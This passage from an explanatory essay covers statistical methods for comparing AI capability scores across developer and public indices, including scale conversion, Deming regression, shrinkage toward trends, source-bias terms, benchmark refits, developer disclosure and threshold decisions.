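Subtracting Astra's newest score from Fable 5.1's oldest would give a lead of 13 points, which no version of the index shows. The lead also shrank from one version to the next, because the company dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and added other tests, including Terminal-Bench. Comparing scores within one version removes the differences between versions, but the lead still depends on the choice of benchmarks.

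Dividing the gap between two scores by the yearly trend on the same index removes the anchor models' effect on the size of the gap. In Epoch AI's September table, Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 4.8 points. With a frontier trend of 14 points a year, that lead equals about four months of progress.

This method can't compare a model that has only an AECI score with one that has only an ECI score. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are such a pair, since Anthropic's cards give few figures for other companies' models. Comparing them requires converting between the two scores.

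### Converting one scale to the other

Converting a score from one index to the other requires models with scores on both. The reader plots these models' scores on one index against their scores on the other, fits a straight line and reads the new model's converted score off the line.

Four Claude models have published pairs of AECI and ECI scores from the spring and summer of 2026, too few for a reliable conversion between the two. An ordinary regression that predicts the ECI from the AECI gives a slope of 0.75 ECI points per AECI point, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.3. An AECI score of 170 would convert to an ECI of 168, with a 95% range from 161 to 176. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the four AECI scores come from two cards with different sets of benchmarks.

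Ordinary regression also assumes that the score it converts from is exact. Noise in that score spreads the points out sideways and makes the line too flat. Deming regression, a standard method for data with errors in both variables, corrects for this:

slope = (P − r × D + √((P − r × D)² + 4 × r × C²)) / (2 × C)

P is the variance of the public scores, D is the variance of the developer's scores, and C is the covariance between the two sets of scores, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The ratio r is the error variance of the public scores divided by that of the developer's scores.

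Suppose, for illustration, that the two scales are identical, the shared models' true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the errors have standard deviations of 2 points for the developer and 1 point for the public index. Then D is 40 (36 + 4), P is 37 (36 + 1), C is 36 and r is 0.25. Ordinary regression gives a slope of 36/40, or 0.90, so its estimate for a model 20 points above the average would be 2 points too low. Deming regression gives the correct slope of 1.00.

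The correction requires the size of both errors, which readers seldom know. Assuming the errors are equal would give a slope of 0.96. Anthropic's published intervals may also be half as wide as they should be, which would distort r further.

Like the linking error inside Anthropic's own fit, the error of a conversion grows beyond the range of the shared models. The next table continues the invented example with eight shared models averaging 145. The last column combines the error of the line with the new model's own error of 2 points:

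| Developer's score for the new model | Error of the line | Total error of the converted score |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 155 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 165 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 175 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Anyone who publishes a conversion should test it on models left out of the fit. Ho and colleagues did this when they converted capability scores into METR's time horizons, fitting the line to a random 60% of the models and checking it on the other 40%. But a random split mostly tests models within the capability range of the fitted ones. Leaving out the strongest models would better test a conversion meant for new flagships.

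Converting a score to another scale can also give a value too high for that scale to measure. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicted a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours. The paper therefore also predicted 80% horizons, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. These were 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, both of which METR can measure.

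A line fitted to Claude models may not work for other companies' models, because Anthropic's internal benchmarks can hide strengths that all Claude models share.

### Pulling a new score towards the trend

A reader who has a single noisy score for a new model usually also knows how fast earlier models improved. Shrinkage combines the two by giving each a weight of 1 divided by its variance:

combined estimate = (trend / T² + score / S²) / (1/T² + 1/S²)

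standard deviation = 1 / √(1/T² + 1/S²)

S is the standard error of the score. T is the standard deviation of the trend's prediction, which must include both the uncertainty in the line and the usual scatter of real models around it. Suppose the trend predicts 160 with a standard deviation of 2, and the new score is 165 with a standard error of 4. The trend gets 80% of the weight and the score 20%, so the combined estimate is 161.0, with a standard deviation of about 1.8.

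Record scores need this correction most, because a model is more likely to set a record when its error is positive. In Epoch's September table, the top four models are within 1.4 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If all four were equally capable and their errors were independent, the highest score would be 1.9 points too high on average. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would still be 1.3 points too high relative to the other three.

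The main objection to shrinkage is that it hides real jumps. Mythos Preview scored about 5.5 points above Anthropic's older trend. With standard deviations of 2 points for both the trend and the score, shrinkage would have halved that to 2.8 points. If the score's standard error was actually 4, only 1.1 points would have remained. But the next three Claude models at the top of the AECI scored 6.2, 5.3 and 3.8 points above the same trend, which brings the average for the four to 5.2. If they all reflect a single jump and their errors of 2 points are independent, the combined estimate rises to 4.2 points, but the scores needed to calculate it weren't all available until September, five months after the card for Mythos Preview.

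Ho and colleagues extrapolated the public index's trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Reasoning models arrived that month, so the earlier trend did not reflect them.

A partial remedy is to allow for a jump in advance. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the new model follows the trend, at 160 with a standard deviation of 2, and a 10% chance that it has jumped, to 168 with a standard deviation of 4. The score again has a standard error of 4:

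| Observed score | Simple shrinkage | Probability of a jump | Estimate allowing for a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 161.0 | 12% | 161.7 |
| 170 | 162.0 | 50% | 165.5 |
| 175 | 163.0 | 92% | 170.8 |

The method still pulls a moderately high score most of the way back to the trend, but it leaves an extreme one mostly unchanged. Its drawback is that someone has to choose the 10% figure, and people who choose different figures will disagree most about scores between moderately high and extreme.

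Shrunken scores are unsuitable for testing whether progress has sped up, because they already assume the old trend. Epoch AI's published scores can be used for this because they do not make that assumption. Shrinkage is for estimating a single model's capability after that test.

### Adding a term for source bias

When the same model has a developer's score and a public score on comparable scales, a reader can average them with the same kind of weights. But a developer's error bar leaves out the possibility that its methods favour its own models. Past gaps between developer and outside scores give an idea of how large that effect is:

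widened variance = (developer's standard error)² + (spread of past gaps)²

In an invented example, a developer reports a score of 166 with a standard error of 2, and the public score is 162 with a standard error of 3. Past gaps between the two scores averaged zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the developer's standard error increases from 2 to 3.6 (√(2² + 3²)).

| Treatment of the developer's score | Weight of the developer's score | Combined estimate | Standard error |
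|---|---|---|---|
| Reported error only | 69% | 164.8 | 1.7 |
| With the source-bias term | 41% | 163.6 | 2.3 |

If past gaps clearly tended in one direction, the reader should first subtract the average gap from the developer's score. The spread of past gaps already includes the ordinary errors of both indices, so adding all of it to the score's margin of error counts some error twice. That is acceptable as a precaution, and a statistician with data on many past gaps could subtract the excess.

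More results from the developer would barely reduce the widened error. Jo and Wilson argue that question phrasing, model settings and surrounding context shift a model's results systematically, whereas the usual theories treat such deviations as random noise. Averaging over more results reduces random noise but not a shift common to all of them. In the example, four times as many results would halve the developer's own error from 2 points to 1 but reduce the widened error only from 3.6 to 3.2.

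For Anthropic, there are only four published pairs of AECI and ECI scores so far, and the gaps between the two scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With so few pairs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.4 points, even if the gaps are independent and normally distributed. A reader could supplement these pairs with gaps on single benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Anthropic's result for Opus 4.8 was about 4 percentage points above the one from Artificial Analysis, or 1.5 index points at a slope of 0.1.

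The calculation above also treats the two scores as independent, which is wrong for the AECI and the ECI because they share part of their data. If all results are equally noisy, the correlation between the errors of two averages is

shared results / √(developer's results × public results)

With 36 results in the developer's score, 16 in the public score and 12 in both, the correlation between the two scores is 12/√(36 × 16), or 0.5. The combined estimate of 163.6 then has a standard error of 2.6, rather than the 2.3 obtained by treating the scores as independent. The public score alone has a standard error of 3, so counting the shared results twice accounted for more than 40% of the apparent gain in precision.

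A gap between the two scores doesn't show which one is wrong. Safeguards may have lowered the public score, or outside testers may have used weaker software around the model. The bias term measures how much the sources disagree, and widening only the developer's variance assumes the developer is less reliable.

### Refitting by source

Anyone with Epoch's table of results can look for bias by removing the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported results, refitting the index and comparing the scores. Removing any 14 benchmarks would change the scores, so a fair comparison also needs, say, 100 refits that each leave out 14 benchmarks chosen at random. If the scores of a company's models fall further without the developer-reported benchmarks than in 95 of the 100 random refits, selective reporting or training towards those tests becomes a plausible explanation.

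Ho and colleagues ran a related test in 2025. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had published a result on it. They fitted the models' capabilities separately on nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others, all from 2024 onwards so that the two groups were about equally hard. To put the two fits on one scale, they added one benchmark to both groups as an anchor, and they repeated the test with a different anchor each time.

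On average, models scored 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks, which is about 3 ECI points, or two to three months of progress. The conversion is rough because each anchor sets a slightly different scale. For comparison, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random 100 times per anchor. Depending on the anchor, between 10% and 37% of the random splits produced a gap at least as large, so the result is not statistically significant.

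This result is weak evidence against a bias. Random splits often produced gaps of the same size, so the test could easily have missed a real bias of a few points. The test also averages over all companies and models, while readers mostly want to know about one company's newest model. It sorts benchmarks by whether companies publish results on them, rather than sorting individual results by who produced them.

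Trends change less than individual scores when the benchmarks change. When Ho and colleagues refitted the index on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 on the full set. The middle 95% of rates ranged from 0.43 to 0.64, about a fifth below and above the median.

Instead of removing results, a statistician can keep them all and estimate an effect for each source:

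expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability + source effect − difficulty)))

A source effect of 3 means that results from that source make a model look 3 index points more capable. Including source effects keeps the links between benchmarks, but it works only if the data let the fit separate them from everything else. If all results on a benchmark came from developers, and all of them inflated their results by 3 index points, the fit would treat the benchmark as 3 points easier and nobody could detect the inflation.

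Differences between companies are easier to detect. Suppose two companies' models do equally well on independent tests, but on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 the first company reports 73% and the second reports 62%, a gap of 5 index points. The higher score could be inflated, or the first company's model could be better at that subject. We can tell which only if the company and an outsider both test the same model on the same benchmark, and few such pairs of scores exist.

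A custom index from Epoch AI's online explorer may only partly replace a refit. If custom selections work like Epoch's scores for single fields, developer-reported results would still have some influence on the benchmark difficulties after a reader deselects them. Outsiders can't refit the AECI.

### What developers could disclose

Developers have good reasons to keep internal benchmarks private, including the risk of contamination. Outside testers also keep some tests private for this reason. According to TRT Haber, Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index from 20% to 45% over the September versions and aims to raise it further. A list of internal benchmarks would also show competitors which skills a company is working on. McCandlish raised a similar commercial concern about METR's assessment.

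Those reasons apply to the questions and, to some extent, to the list of benchmarks, but most of the information readers need reveals neither. An overlap table shows which models have results on which benchmarks. It could list internal benchmarks by code number, with only their broad field, difficulty and slope. Readers could then estimate the linking error, see how many hard benchmarks determine a new model's score, and calculate how much data the AECI and the ECI share.

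Joint draws would reveal even less, since a file of 4,000 draws for ten models would contain 40,000 index scores and no benchmark data. Readers could use it to calculate the probability that one model is ahead of another, or an interval for the slope ratio, while accounting for correlations between errors. Anthropic could publish its 100 refits instead, though readers would have to widen the resulting spread.

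If a description of the AECI's benchmarks named only broad categories, readers would learn what kinds of skill the index covers but could not calculate an error from that description. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures item by item, gave Anthropic a 1 for describing how it acquires training data, based on a passage with that level of detail. The passage names categories such as public web pages, third-party data and data from users who opted in.

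Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators document and justify their modelling decisions. For a capability index, evaluators could use the card to state that the fit assumes a single ability, how it treats different settings of the same model, and which sources of error the interval includes. Readers could then see two of the problems with Anthropic's error bars, the missing correction for overlapping refits and the models that every refit shares, without Anthropic disclosing any data.

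Outside testing can supply data that documents can't. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. If such testers also ran a few public benchmarks on the Mythos configuration, Epoch could give it a general score. Four results in the middle of the range would be enough, and the score would have an error of about 2 points if the model typically deviates by 4 points on each benchmark.

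The link between the two indices would also improve if a trusted outsider ran Anthropic's internal benchmarks on other companies' models. But the questions would have to pass through those companies' systems, and Anthropic might refuse for the same reason some evaluators refused to run private questions on Fable 5.

Auditors with access to internal data, as METR had, can check the list of benchmarks, repeat the fit with suspicious results excluded, and see scores for unreleased models. Everyone else has to trust the auditors' judgement, particularly where the developer removes the supporting evidence from the published version.

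### Choosing a method for the question

The best way to tell which of two models is better is to compare them within one index, using the share of joint draws if it is available. Converting a score between indices is worth trying only when the gap between the models is large. In the invented example above, a converted score of 165 has an error of 3.5 points. If the other model's score has an independent error of 2 points, a two-point lead gives only a 69% probability that the leading model is better.

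A jump is best reported with both its raw and shrunken estimates, which for Mythos Preview were 5.5 and 2.8 points above the trend. The raw estimate is probably too high if the model drew attention because of its record score, and the shrunken one is too low if something fundamental has changed. Repeating the fit with a different curve is also useful. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well (R² was 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the S-shaped curve). So if a jump is much smaller under one curve than the other, its size depends on an assumption that the data can't settle.

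A threshold decision depends on the probability that the model has crossed the threshold and on how harmful each possible mistake would be relative to the other. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model's true score exceeds 165. The combined estimate of 163.6, with an error of 2.6, is below the threshold, but the probability that the model has crossed it is about 30%. If failing to act in time would be nine times as harmful as acting unnecessarily, the company should act whenever that probability exceeds 10%. Shrinkage with a narrow trend is dangerous here because it makes failing to act in time more likely.

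False alarms are also common when the threshold concerns the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues tested a version of the slope-ratio method on simulated data. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If a doubling has a prior probability of 20% and the method detects 90% of real ones, an alarm raises the probability only to 37%, using the average false-alarm rate. That is enough to justify a closer investigation, which is how Ho and colleagues recommend using the method. If the policy also requires determining whether AI caused the acceleration, the investigators need access to the company's internal data.
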